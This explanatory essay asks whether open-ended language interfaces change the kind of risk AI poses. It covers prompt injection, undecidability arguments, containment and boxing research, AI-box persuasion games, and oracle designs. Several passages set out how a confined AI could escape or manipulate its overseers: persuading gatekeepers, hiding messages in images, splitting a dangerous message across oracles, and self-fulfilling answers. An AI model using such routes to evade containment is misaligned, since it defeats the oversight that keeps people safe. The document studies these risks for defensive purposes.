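# Do high-bandwidth interfaces change the kind of risk an AI system poses?

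## What is a high-bandwidth interface, and when does a risk change in kind?

An AI system's interface is the set of channels through which it receives input and gives output, including any tools it can operate. A chess program has a narrow interface, since it takes in a position and returns a move. So does AlphaFold, which takes in a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts its shape. Systems with high-bandwidth interfaces, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, accept ordinary language, whole documents and images, and answer in whatever form the request calls for. People who think about AI risk disagree on whether a high-bandwidth interface makes a system dangerous in a different way, or only gives a capable system more ways to be useful and harmful.

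Open-ended interfaces are older than capable AI. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that played a therapist by matching patterns in whatever its users typed. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) recounts that people who knew how simple the program was still had the impression of empathy. Conversation became the usual way to use AI only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By late 2025 ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together had billions of monthly users.

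### Tokens and the context window

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. It processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model's predictions fit an enormous body of text. The weights don't change when someone uses the model. The model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. A chatbot runs this loop on a conversation, so the model continues the text after the user's message with a reply.

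The context window is all the text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the developer documentation for Claude, compares it to working memory, as distinct from the text the model learned from, and counts the model's reply as part of it. Several Claude models have windows of a million tokens, and one request can include up to 600 images or PDF pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* reports that text, images, audio and video share the model's million-token window.

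Models also use tools by reading and writing tokens. A model with access to a search engine writes a search request, the surrounding software runs it, and the results come back as more tokens for the model to continue from.

### How many bits go through

Bandwidth is how much information a channel can carry, in bits per message or per second. One bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question. A channel that offers N possible messages carries at most log₂ N bits per use, and at most n × log₂ N bits over n uses.

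We can compare three hypothetical cases: a chess position with 35 legal moves, an image classifier (a program that names what a picture shows) with 1,000 labels, and a language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

| Message | Possibilities | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One chess move | 35 | about 5 |
| One label from the classifier | 1,000 | about 10 |
| One token | 128,000 | about 17 |
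| One picture given to the classifier | 224 × 224 pixels, 3 colours, 8 bits each | about 1.2 million |
| A reply of 128,000 tokens | 128,000 for each token | about 2.2 million |
| An input of a million tokens | 128,000 for each token | about 17 million |

The figures for text are upper limits, and real documents fall far below them because grammar and meaning make the next word largely predictable. A model also doesn't make full use of everything it receives. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the context window fills, an effect it calls context rot.

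The size of the input cannot be what matters. The picture in the table is 1.2 million bits, equal to about 71,000 tokens of text or a short book, yet nobody thinks an image classifier is dangerous because its pictures are large.

Counting output bits doesn't quite identify a high-bandwidth interface either, although the classifier's 10 bits are far fewer than the 2.2 million of a long reply. The count measures how many different messages are possible, not what they can be about. Suppose a protein model returns a structure of 3,000 atoms, with three coordinates for each and 16 bits per coordinate. That makes 144,000 bits, as much as some 8,500 tokens, but the interface is still narrow in the sense used here because its outputs come from a small or fixed format. The coordinates describe a shape, while a text of 8,500 tokens could be a legal threat, a love letter, a working program or instructions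 to another machine.

"High-bandwidth" is therefore a slightly misleading name. A high-bandwidth interface accepts open-ended language, documents, images or sound and answers in open-ended form. That openness brings high data rates with it, but any argument that these interfaces pose a special danger has to rest on the openness.

### What "direct access" could mean

People who see a special danger in such interfaces often say that language gives direct access to cognitive processing. The phrase covers three quite different situations, and an argument that shifts between them can look stronger than it is.

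In one of them, an outsider's text steers the model's computation. This happens whenever anyone uses a language model, since every token in the context window can affect the probabilities of the next one. The outsider may be the user, or the author of a web page or email that the model reads on the user's behalf. When such an author's text makes the model follow him instead of the user, security researchers call it prompt injection. This access is limited because instructions and examples change a deployed model's responses but not its parameters, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of how AI could contribute to global catastrophe. Text given in a chat does not automatically become lasting knowledge in the weights, although the surrounding software may save it and feed it back later.

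"Direct access" can also run the other way, from the model's text to a person's reasoning, as in the early case of ELIZA. "Direct" is a rather strong word for this, because readers interpret, doubt and forget what they read, and books and speeches also influence people through language. A conversational system, however, can fit each reply to what the person has just written. Experiments are needed to determine whether this makes it more persuasive than other text.

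In the most literal sense, a high-bandwidth interface lets someone read or edit the model's internals, meaning its weights or the intermediate numbers it computes on its way to a reply. Developers have this access, as does anyone who has downloaded the weights of an openly released model, but a person typing into a chat window does not. Researchers working on confining AI systems have long drawn this distinction. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists requirements for a secure environment in which to test artificial general intelligence (AGI, a hypothetical system with human-level ability across most domains). One requirement is that the environment block unintended input and output channels. A separate one is that a programmer who inspects the system's state with a debugger sees the computation that actually took place. A conversational channel doesn't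 provide that view, however wide it is, and a model's safety is much harder to check without it.

A chat interface lets outsiders steer the model's computation and lets the model address a reader's reasoning, but it does not give direct access to the internals. An argument that depends on literal access is about access to the weights, which depends on who holds the files.

### The claim and the reply

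The claim is that an AI system that people can talk to and give whole documents is dangerous in a different way from one with a narrow interface, because outsiders can use language to influence the system's processing and the system can use it to influence how readers think. The strongest version of the claim is that nobody can establish in advance that such a system is safe, and that any assurance of its safety is an illusion.

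The philosopher Forrest Landry comes close to the strong version in the Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, a podcast conversation from March 2023. He was especially concerned that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that day, could take in several kinds of input and correlate them. He compared judging an AI system's safety to deciding whether a message from an alien civilisation is safe to read before anyone has read it, and he held that such a judgement is impossible even in principle. Landry distinguishes narrow AI, which works within one domain, from general AI, which works in many. This distinction is based on capability rather than interface. The two often coincide, but ELIZA had an open interface and hardly any capability, and a very capable general system could be placed behind a channel that passes only "yes" and "no".

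The reply is that no kind of interface is especially dangerous, because risk depends on what a system can do, what it can reach and who uses it. An interface matters only to the extent that it changes one of these. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that two copies of the same model can pose different risks if one runs in an isolated test environment while the other talks to users and operates tools.

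Narrow systems provide examples that support the reply. In the Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, recorded later the same month, Landry's host Jim Rutt described a police state that identifies faces, tracks where everyone is and sends officers to harass likely demonstrators. The facial identification needs only the classifier's interface, which takes in a picture and returns a name. The danger comes from the cameras, the records and the police who act on the identifications.

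### Three tests for a change in kind

Much of this disagreement could become an argument about words, since any difference in degree can be made to sound like a difference in kind if it is described dramatically enough. Three tests make the question more definite. They are not equally important, and an interface could pass one and fail the others.

**Does a new route to harm appear?** A route is a causal path from the system to the damage. It has to be new compared with narrow AI systems, but not with all technology. For example, ordinary software can already be hijacked by a document it reads, and Landry mentions virus scanners that look for documents with hidden macros. But a chess program cannot follow instructions in a stranger's email, so this route counts as new. The same harm done faster, or by more people, would not count as a new route.

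Ghosh and colleagues offer some evidence on this test. They rate nine types of harm for five classes of system, including language models without a conversational interface, chatbots of any kind (even simple rule-based ones), and chatbots built on language models. They rate task-specific systems such as AlphaFold as largely free of three types: damage to relationships, loss of users' control over their own judgements, and new means of abuse such as deepfakes and sexual images made without consent. They link the first two strongly only to chatbots built on language models, and at most partly to language models without a conversational interface or to chatbots in general. This suggests that a conversational interface adds to these harms when the model behind it is capable. They link deepfakes and non-consensual images strongly to language models with or without a conversational interface, and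 hardly at all to chatbots in general, so by their ratings the model matters more than the interface for these harms. The ratings are their own judgements, not measurements, and they concern social harms rather than the catastrophes Landry has in mind.

**Does a safeguard that works for narrow interfaces fail in principle?** A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harmful behaviour, including training, filters and limits on access. It fails in principle if no amount of extra effort would restore it. The strongest version of the claim, that safety is an illusion, depends on this test because a safeguard that only takes more effort can still work.

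A risk might change in kind when people can no longer vet every possible output in advance. A person could go through a classifier's 1,000 labels in an afternoon and decide what any connected machinery may do in response to each. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 16 billion two-token sequences and about 10⁵¹ ten-token sequences, far too many for anyone to review. Other safeguards, such as filters and limits on tools, remain available because they don't require a list of every output.

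The image classifier has 2 to the power of 1.2 million possible input pictures, and nobody has tested it on more than a tiny fraction of them. The argument that open interfaces can never be safe because no one can try every input is too strong, since it would imply that the classifier can never be safe either.

A restricted format offers less protection than it seems to if the system is clever enough. Babcock and colleagues consider limiting an AGI's output to a small number of multiple-choice questions. They judge this effective against a system that might persuade people to release it, but say it would make the system much less useful. They also note that a system limited to producing images could hide messages in them, or code that exploits flaws in the software that displays them.

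**Does the harm no longer follow from capability and access alone?** Access means the tools, data, accounts and people that a system can act on or through. This test is central to the disagreement because, according to the reply, capability, access and the user's identity account for everything. To apply it, one would hold all three fixed, change only the interface and see whether the risk changes.

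The definition counts people as a form of access, and Sienicki and Sienicki observe that even a text-only interface has indirect influence when people rely on its recommendations. A defender of the reply could therefore attribute every effect of conversation to "access to people", which would make the reply impossible to refute. A fair test compares two interfaces while keeping the people and their powers the same. For example, a doctor could receive a model's risk score from 1 to 10 for each patient, or discuss each patient with the same model, with the same records open and the same authority to prescribe. If she makes worse decisions after the discussions than after the scores, the interface has had an effect that capability and access do not explain.

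## Why do some argue that such interfaces make safety an illusion?

The strongest version of the claim needs a reason why no amount of work beforehand could show that a system with an open interface is safe. One argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can list in advance everything that people might type, upload or show to such a system.
2. The system responds to all of this material, across many domains, and can combine what it takes from each.
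3. Nobody can predict its response to an input without running it on that input.
4. Therefore no check that anyone makes beforehand can assure safety.

This argument is a reconstruction from Landry's two conversations with Rutt. Landry says something close to each line, but about general AI, and he never singles out interfaces. When he speaks of bandwidth on the Jim Rutt Show, he means a computer's processing power compared with a brain's. The illusion he describes is the benefit that people expect from AGI.

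Landry mainly argues that competition between companies and states will keep favouring machines that persist and multiply until, over generations, they have displaced people and the conditions that life needs. He thinks no engineering could hold this process back, partly because of Rice's theorem, a result about the limits of algorithms. A commenter on *The control problem*, a LessWrong post inspired by Landry, summarised the post as claiming that AI safety is logically impossible because machines and humans need different environments. That reasoning would apply to a factory robot as much as to a chatbot, so it does not depend on the kind of interface.

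### Landry's five conditions

In the first conversation on the Jim Rutt Show, Landry saw a sign that GPT-4 was already general in one specific sense: it could relate several kinds of input to one another and so respond on the basis of several domains at once. He then used the example of a message from an alien civilisation to explain why nobody could vouch for the safety of such a system. The message might carry a virus, a program or an idea that harms whoever takes it in. Landry treats the message as code, so checking whether it is safe means using one algorithm to examine another for some property. Reading the message would show whether it is safe, but only by exposing the reader to the risk, and he thinks the same is true of running an AI system to see what it does.

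The comparison leaves out that developers can run a copy of a model thousands of times and send its replies to a log file that no other machine acts on. Testing the model this way is much less risky than using it, though how much less depends on how well the test environment confines a capable system.

According to Landry, assuring that a system is safe requires an assessor to know its inputs, model its internal workings, predict its outputs, judge whether those outputs are safe, and be able to block inputs or outputs when they are not. If any one of these conditions fails, safety can't be assured. Landry argues that all five fail, some for mathematical reasons and others because of physical limits such as quantum uncertainty.

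He makes weaker and stronger versions of this claim. The weakest is that people cannot *always* know a system's inputs completely or predict its outputs, which is true even of simple machines like a washing machine. Later he grants that people can get a rough idea of both, but says this falls short of the standard an aviation regulator would set for an aircraft. That is a plausible complaint about the present state of engineering. He also says that in the general case nobody can establish that a system will be even 10% aligned with human interests for even ten minutes. Only this last claim, which rests on Rice's theorem, would make safety an illusion.

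### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem grew out of Alan Turing's 1936 proof about the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Turing proved that no general method can do this for every program and every input.

The proof assumes that a checker, H, can correctly determine whether any program stops on any input. A programmer could then write a program, D, that takes the text of any program P and uses H to check whether P would stop if it received its own text as input. D goes into an endless loop if H reports that P stops, and stops if H reports that P runs forever. When D is given its own text, P is D itself, so D runs forever if H reports that it stops, and stops if H reports that it runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

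In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property, such as never printing the word *fire*. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

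Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) gave the peer-reviewed version of the argument as it applies to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. The paper is about superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more intelligent than any human. They suppose that a function Harm(R, D) can decide whether a program R will harm humans when it runs on input D. A containment system could use this function to block every harmful run and allow the rest.

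They then construct a program that runs another program T on an input I and, if and only if T stops, carries out an instruction that harms people. Applying Harm to this program would therefore show whether T stops on I, for every T and I. Turing had proved that impossible, so Harm cannot exist either.

The argument so far applies to programs in general. Alfonseca and colleagues extend it to superintelligence by assuming that the machine can simulate any program and that its input is as complex as the state of the world. The second assumption is the closest their argument comes to a premise about interfaces.

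In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) disputes even the general result, using a separate formalism for traits such as being contained or moral. He concludes that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait, so deciding this is not necessarily impossible. Fox still considers certainty very hard to achieve, because it requires a mathematical proof based on exact descriptions of both the system and the trait.

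### Every program, or this one?

Even if Alfonseca and colleagues are right about Harm, their theorem only rules out a method that works for *every* program. People may still be able to find out whether a particular program causes harm. For example, a program that prints one harmless sentence and stops is entirely predictable. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

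The busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues use as an illustration, is a harder case of the same thing. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A busy beaver is the machine that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping, among all machines with the same number of internal states. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. When the paper appeared, it was still unknown whether about 40 machines with five states ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of them with a computer-checked proof, though the general problem remains unsolvable.

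However, undecidability can arise even with a single system. If a fixed machine can run any program it receives as input, and the input can be of any length, then each input is in effect a new program, and no algorithm can decide, for all inputs, what the machine will do. This gives the argument about interfaces some force, because a page of instructions, unlike a chess position, can be a program.

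One weakness of this argument is that premise 3 is also true of a web browser, which runs code from every site its user visits. Browser makers deny all scripts free access to the user's files, without trying to predict what each script will do. That rule protects the user whatever the script contains, unless the browser itself has a flaw. So premise 3 can be true and the conclusion still false, because some safeguards work without predicting what they guard against.

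The other is that a language model has limits. Its context window holds a fixed number of tokens, the software caps the length of its reply, and each token takes a fixed amount of computation, so every run ends. If random sampling is turned off, a tester could in principle run the model on every possible input and see whether it ever produces a given sentence. The search would take too long to be practical, but it would finish, so the question is decidable. The obstacle is the size of the search, which Rice's theorem does not address.

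Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, tries to extend the impossibility to finite machines. He relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it holds in all finite structures. But he applies it to the class of all finite hardware configurations, which is infinite, while any real data centre is a single member of that class. He also asks for a certificate that is infallible, complete and tractable at once. Engineers routinely give up one of these properties. Exhaustive search is not tractable, a checker that sometimes answers "don't know" is not complete, and ordinary testing is not infallible.

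*The verification gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) to support the view that no universal algorithm can guarantee safe behaviour. Melo and colleagues do conclude that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but they add that people can construct provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations already proved aligned. Whether anyone could build a useful general assistant this way is a separate and much harder question.

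Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the objection that particular programs can still be proved safe. They respond that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for train scheduling. They argue that a superintelligence could not help with epidemics or poverty under such restrictions. CSER replies that developers could build even a very capable AI so that it does not execute arbitrary programs, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. Many current AI agents write and run their own code, so developers have mostly not taken this approach. But a language model needs a tool to run code, and an operator can withhold that tool without restricting the conversation.

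CSER also concedes that a system can be predictable in principle but too complicated to predict in practice. This is a more serious problem for today's models than undecidability.

### Bridges and a million test prompts

Rutt made a similar point in the second conversation. He said that no engineer can guarantee a bridge will survive every conceivable earthquake or wind, or even that traffic will never set off a runaway vibration. Engineers reduce the risk until the bridge is safe enough to open. Rutt concluded that AI safety is an engineering problem and that Rice's theorem has little bearing on it.

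Landry answered that bridge engineers have equations for stress and load, and that real bridges behave much as those equations predict. Nobody has an equivalent model of an AI system. In his view, there is no approximation for more analysis to improve, and he compared analyzing an AI system to adding terms to an infinite sum that never settles on a value.

Landry is right that neural networks lack anything like structural mechanics. But the stronger statement doesn't follow from Rice's theorem, which concerns yes-or-no answers that must always be correct, not how often a system fails. Alfonseca and colleagues start from the same mathematics but allow for approximate solutions, which they say could at best make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. Landry also calls AI systems fundamentally chaotic, but chaotic systems can still have predictable statistics. Forecasters cannot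 say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next April, but they know roughly how many wet days April has.

Rutt also suggested gathering this kind of statistics by sending a model a million test inputs and recording the outputs. If a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a million tests, this chance drops to 5% when p is about 3 in a million. So a tester who sees no failures can say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million. For a service that handles a billion requests a day, this would still allow up to about 3,000 failures daily. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful the failures are, since a failure could be a rude reply or a usable recipe for a nerve agent.

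The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the requests the system will later receive. Attackers break this assumption because they look for inputs that make the system fail and reuse the ones they find.

Landry challenged the same assumption on different grounds. He broadly accepted the value of testing, but said that it breaks down once a system's outputs begin to shape its later inputs. For example, people publish what ChatGPT writes, and the next model trains on those pages. Testers' earlier statistics may then no longer describe the system's inputs, and nobody knows beforehand which features of its behaviour will matter. This feedback can also happen quickly, within a single task, as when an AI agent edits a file and reads it again an hour later.

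This is a better objection than the one from Rice's theorem. It supports the conclusion that test results go out of date and that testers have to keep testing after release, but it doesn't show that the results were worthless when the testers obtained them.

### How much can testers cover?

Premise 1 is true, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 128,000¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁵¹⁰, possible 100-token prompts. A machine that had tested a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered about one in 10⁴⁷⁵.

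Most of these prompts are gibberish, but excluding the gibberish still leaves an enormous number. If only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens (about a paragraph), far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Other software has the same problem, as the number of possible inputs shows:

| System and input | Digits in the number of possible inputs |
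|---|---|
| A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers | 39 |
| A language model with a 100-token prompt | 511 |
| The image classifier with one 224 × 224 picture | about 362,500 |
| A language model with a full million-token window | about 5.1 million |

Even the adding circuit cannot be tested on every input. At a billion sums a second, trying every pair of numbers would take about 10²² years. People trust it anyway because it handles each binary digit by the same simple rule, and an engineer can prove from that rule that every sum is correct. An assessor who cannot list all the inputs may still be able to reason about all of them together.

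Nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model. Its weights come from training, so there is no design that gives each part a known job. A proof would also need an exact definition of a safe reply, and none exists, whereas arithmetic defines the correct answer to every sum.

### Does any of this depend on the interface?

Undecidability does not depend on an interface's bandwidth. Busy beaver machines start from a blank tape and so receive no input, yet no general method can predict them. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people already run billions of programs without any formal guarantee, and that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in a nuclear war. They doubt that people's practical confidence in their phones would carry over to a superintelligence, because it could adapt and would be unpredictable. Neither trait requires a chat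 window. Haider, who also argues from the halting problem, defines complete control as full predictability together with total adherence to safety requirements, a standard that hardly any complex software meets.

The classifier shows that the size of the input space doesn't separate open interfaces from narrow ones either. Landry's five conditions are more useful because they show where the two kinds of system differ.

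| Condition | Image classifier with 1,000 labels | Language model with an open interface |
|---|---|---|
| Know the inputs | Impossible to list | Impossible to list |
| Model the system | Only roughly | Only roughly |
| Predict the output | One of 1,000 known labels | One of more replies than anyone could list |
| Judge the output | Compare the label with the picture | Consider the content, the reader and the purpose |
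| Constrain the system | Decide beforehand what each label may set off | Limit its tools and filter its replies |

The differences are nearly all in the output, and the open interface matters most when someone has to judge that output. The same explanation of how to disable a car alarm can help the car's owner or a thief. A label can also do harm in the wrong hands, as Rutt's police state shows. But a narrow system's outputs have a few fixed uses, which an inspector can examine by looking at what the operator has connected to the system. With open-ended text, each reader may use the reply in a way that nobody foresaw.

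High-bandwidth interfaces also make AI systems harder to constrain. Withholding a tool works no matter what the model writes, much as a browser's restrictions work no matter what a script contains. But it doesn't prevent harm from the text itself, such as dangerous instructions or a persuasive lie. Preventing that harm requires training or filters that can tell harmful replies from harmless ones, and only experiments can show how often they make mistakes.

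## Does a narrower channel make a capable system safer?

If the main difficulty with an open interface is judging its output, an obvious remedy is to allow less output. People who worried about very capable AI worked on this idea long before capable chatbots existed. Their usual proposal was an oracle AI, a system confined to answering questions. An oracle has no robots, bank accounts or internet connection. It can affect the world only through the people who read its answers, so the remaining hazard is what it tells them.

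In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered a stricter form of confinement. Developers would build AI systems inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak, and study them there before deciding whether to let them out. He concluded that a truly leakproof system would be pointless, because a useful system has to affect people somehow, and even watching it lets information out. A system that could talk to its developers might also describe the diseases it would cure if they released it, and one that understood psychology well enough would persuade them. Chalmers therefore wanted to limit the information going in as well. Human writing would teach the system how people think, so he advised developers to avoid talking to it and to give it as little information about people as possible.

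Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposed a protocol for tighter confinement, though he claimed only that it might delay the harm. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways of controlling an oracle and found considerable difficulties even with such a restricted system. A related paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, warns that users can fall into traps, be manipulated or come to depend on the oracle, but still rates oracles as strictly safer than general AIs. That seems right, since a system that can both talk and act has all the dangers of one that can only talk.

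Babcock and colleagues were stricter. Past some level of intelligence, they would not allow an untrusted AGI to hold two-way conversations, and past a higher level they would treat even its log files with great care. They did not quantify either level. The distinction makes sense because in a conversation the system can see which argument failed and try another, but it gets no reply to learn from when someone reads its log files.

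### The AI-box games

Babcock and colleagues cite, among other evidence, role-plays that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began in 2002. He had often heard that an AI in sealed hardware would be harmless as long as its programmers could refuse to release it. He offered to test this with two people who said they couldn't imagine what would persuade them to release one. Yudkowsky played the AI, and the other person played a gatekeeper who alone could release it. They talked over a private text channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper hadn't released the AI by the end, Yudkowsky would pay them $10 in the first game and $20 in the second.

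After the second game he wrote down rules. The player in the AI's role can't offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong phrase doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time but can refuse for any reason or none. The players reveal only the outcome unless both agree to share more.

Both gatekeepers let the AI out. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reported three more games, played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. These gatekeepers seemed to him more curious than convinced. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped. Tuxedage reported two other games, one as gatekeeper and one as the AI, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, and rewrote the rules after finding them lacking.

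Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Three releases in five games would fit a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and even that range assumes a random sample, whereas the players were volunteers. Because the conversations are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the gatekeepers gave in to something that would also work outside a game. The rules also help the AI player. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the player can just type that they are providing one, and the cure counts as real in the game. A gatekeeper with $10 at stake may also be more willing to give in than one who believes lives depend on the decision. On the other hand, the AI player was only a human with a few hours to talk, and a more capable system might do better.

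The games also all used open conversation, so they can't show how much a narrower channel would have helped. If the reports are honest, though, they undermine the idea that people who feel certain they would never give in can safely guard the box. Controlled experiments on persuasion are much better evidence of how strongly conversation influences people.

### Choosing from a short list

A k-bit channel can carry any one of 2ᵏ messages, so three bits allow eight possible messages and ten bits allow 1,024. An operator who wants to know what a three-bit answer could lead to has eight cases to examine, however intelligent the system is. A more intelligent system may choose among those eight messages more skilfully or more harmfully, but it can't send any others.

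This protection weakens as the system gives more answers. A thousand choices among eight options carry 3,000 bits, enough for 375 characters at eight bits each, or a paragraph of about 60 words. There are about 10⁹⁰³ possible sequences of such answers, too many for anyone to review.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turned the short list into an explicit design. They make pessimistic assumptions on purpose: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it gets its highest possible reward by escaping, and at least one of its possible outputs would lead people to release it. An oracle that maximises its reward will then produce that output, whatever the question was. Their low-bandwidth oracle takes the output off the menu:

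1. The operators write a list of permitted answers, leaving out any that might lead to the oracle's release. If they want to permit general messages, they estimate the length of the shortest dangerous one and allow only messages shorter than that.
2. The oracle selects an answer from the list.
3. The operators read the answer, act on it and observe what happens.
4. They reward the oracle according to how good the answer turned out to be, and the episode ends.

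Suppose the list names eight companies and the operators want to know whose shares will do best next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward of (n − r)/(n − 1), where n is the number of companies and r is the chosen company's eventual rank. Picking the best company earns 1, the third best 5/7 and the worst 0. This reward gives the oracle an incentive to use all its information about the economy, although its answer carries only three bits.

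Such an oracle could also help with questions whose answers are hard to score. Operators choosing among research projects could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. They could judge this subjectively, without defining success beforehand.

The design depends on each reward covering a single answer. An oracle rewarded for a whole series could give answers that are harmless one at a time but dangerous together. Using several oracles can create the same problem. Suppose the operators trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This works if they can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle. If they can't judge the first half without the second, each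 oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain when people read it. The operators have checked only the 32 possible halves, not the 1,024 messages those halves can form.

Another problem is that the operators read the answer before they know the outcome. If the oracle names a company, investors may buy its shares and make the prediction come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer doesn't change when an answer is announced. With the worst questions, the oracle can use a three-bit answer to make an unlikely outcome likely, which means it is determining the outcome instead of predicting it.

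### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, deals with self-fulfilling answers and puts no limit on their length. It works as follows when the operators want to know, for example, a company's profit next quarter:

1. The oracle produces its forecast, o.
2. A random process decides whether to hide the forecast from everyone. This is called an erasure, and it happens rarely, perhaps once in 100 questions.
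3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do the operators read the forecast.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the forecast. An automatic system waits for the actual profit, F, and gives a reward that depends on how close the forecast came, such as −(F − o)².

The oracle's reward is zero whenever someone reads its forecast, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. It does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads the forecast. With the squared penalty, its best forecast is the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes. If profit would be 6 or 10 with equal probability when nobody reads the forecast, a forecast of 8 has an expected penalty of 4, and a forecast of 6 has an expected penalty of 8.

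Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, rewarding it only for accuracy on forecasts that nobody read. When the forecasts went unread, profits ranged from 0 to 25. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of its unread figure plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody read its forecasts. A network rewarded on published forecasts would do best to predict 10.5 for the same company, because publishing that forecast would raise the profit to 10.5.

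*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by tracing which variables affect which. The actual state of the world doesn't affect the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to change it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the warning to prompt action that makes the prediction false. It also proposes a variant that erases answers only in the world model the system uses for planning, so real operators would still see every answer.

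Armstrong and O'Rourke's original version has several drawbacks. An automatic system has to be able to score the answers. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment even when an erasure has hidden the oracle's answer. After an erasure, the operators must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Learning is also slow. If one question in 100 leads to an erasure, producing 1,000 scored answers would take 100,000 questions.

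More fundamentally, the argument covers only an oracle that maximises exactly this reward. If training left a system with some other aim, a long answer would give it plenty of room to manipulate its readers. Restricting answers to a short list limits what any single answer can contain, whatever the system's aims.

### What a few bits can still do

The number of bits limits how many outcomes a system can choose between, but not how bad they can be. If an officer asks an oracle whether a radar signal is an incoming missile, the answer is one bit, and a wrong "yes" could start a nuclear war if somebody acts on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's short list wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because it excludes only answers that might lead to the oracle's escape.

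A system with a narrow channel can still influence the world through the person who acts on its answers. The effect of a "yes" depends on the question and on what that person has the power to do. This influence may even be hard to notice, because users have little reason to keep checking an oracle that has been right hundreds of times. If they come to depend on it, a single false answer can mislead them, even without a persuasive argument.

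Many short answers can also convey a lot of information together, even without collusion. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one item out of about a million. If an engineer lets an oracle settle a thousand small choices in a machine's design, the design will be largely the oracle's work, even though the engineer wrote every question. Someone then has to review the whole design, which can be as hard as reviewing a long text. A capable system could also hide content in its answers, as in the earlier case of images.

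A three-bit answer still can't contain a working program, a recipe for a poison or a threat tailored to a particular reader. If the operators decide beforehand what they will do after each of the eight possible answers, they leave little room for manipulation. A narrower channel therefore gives real protection against harms that need a long message or a back-and-forth exchange, even when the system's capability and the staff's powers stay the same. It gives much less protection against a wrong answer to a high-stakes question.

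Restricting an oracle to choosing from a list makes it less useful. Somebody has to write the list, so the oracle can pick the best of the ideas that people have already had but can't offer a new one. The operators could extract a new idea through yes-or-no questions, but a reply of 500 tokens contains up to about 8,500 bits, so they might need thousands of questions. The text they assembled would still have all the dangers of any other long reply.

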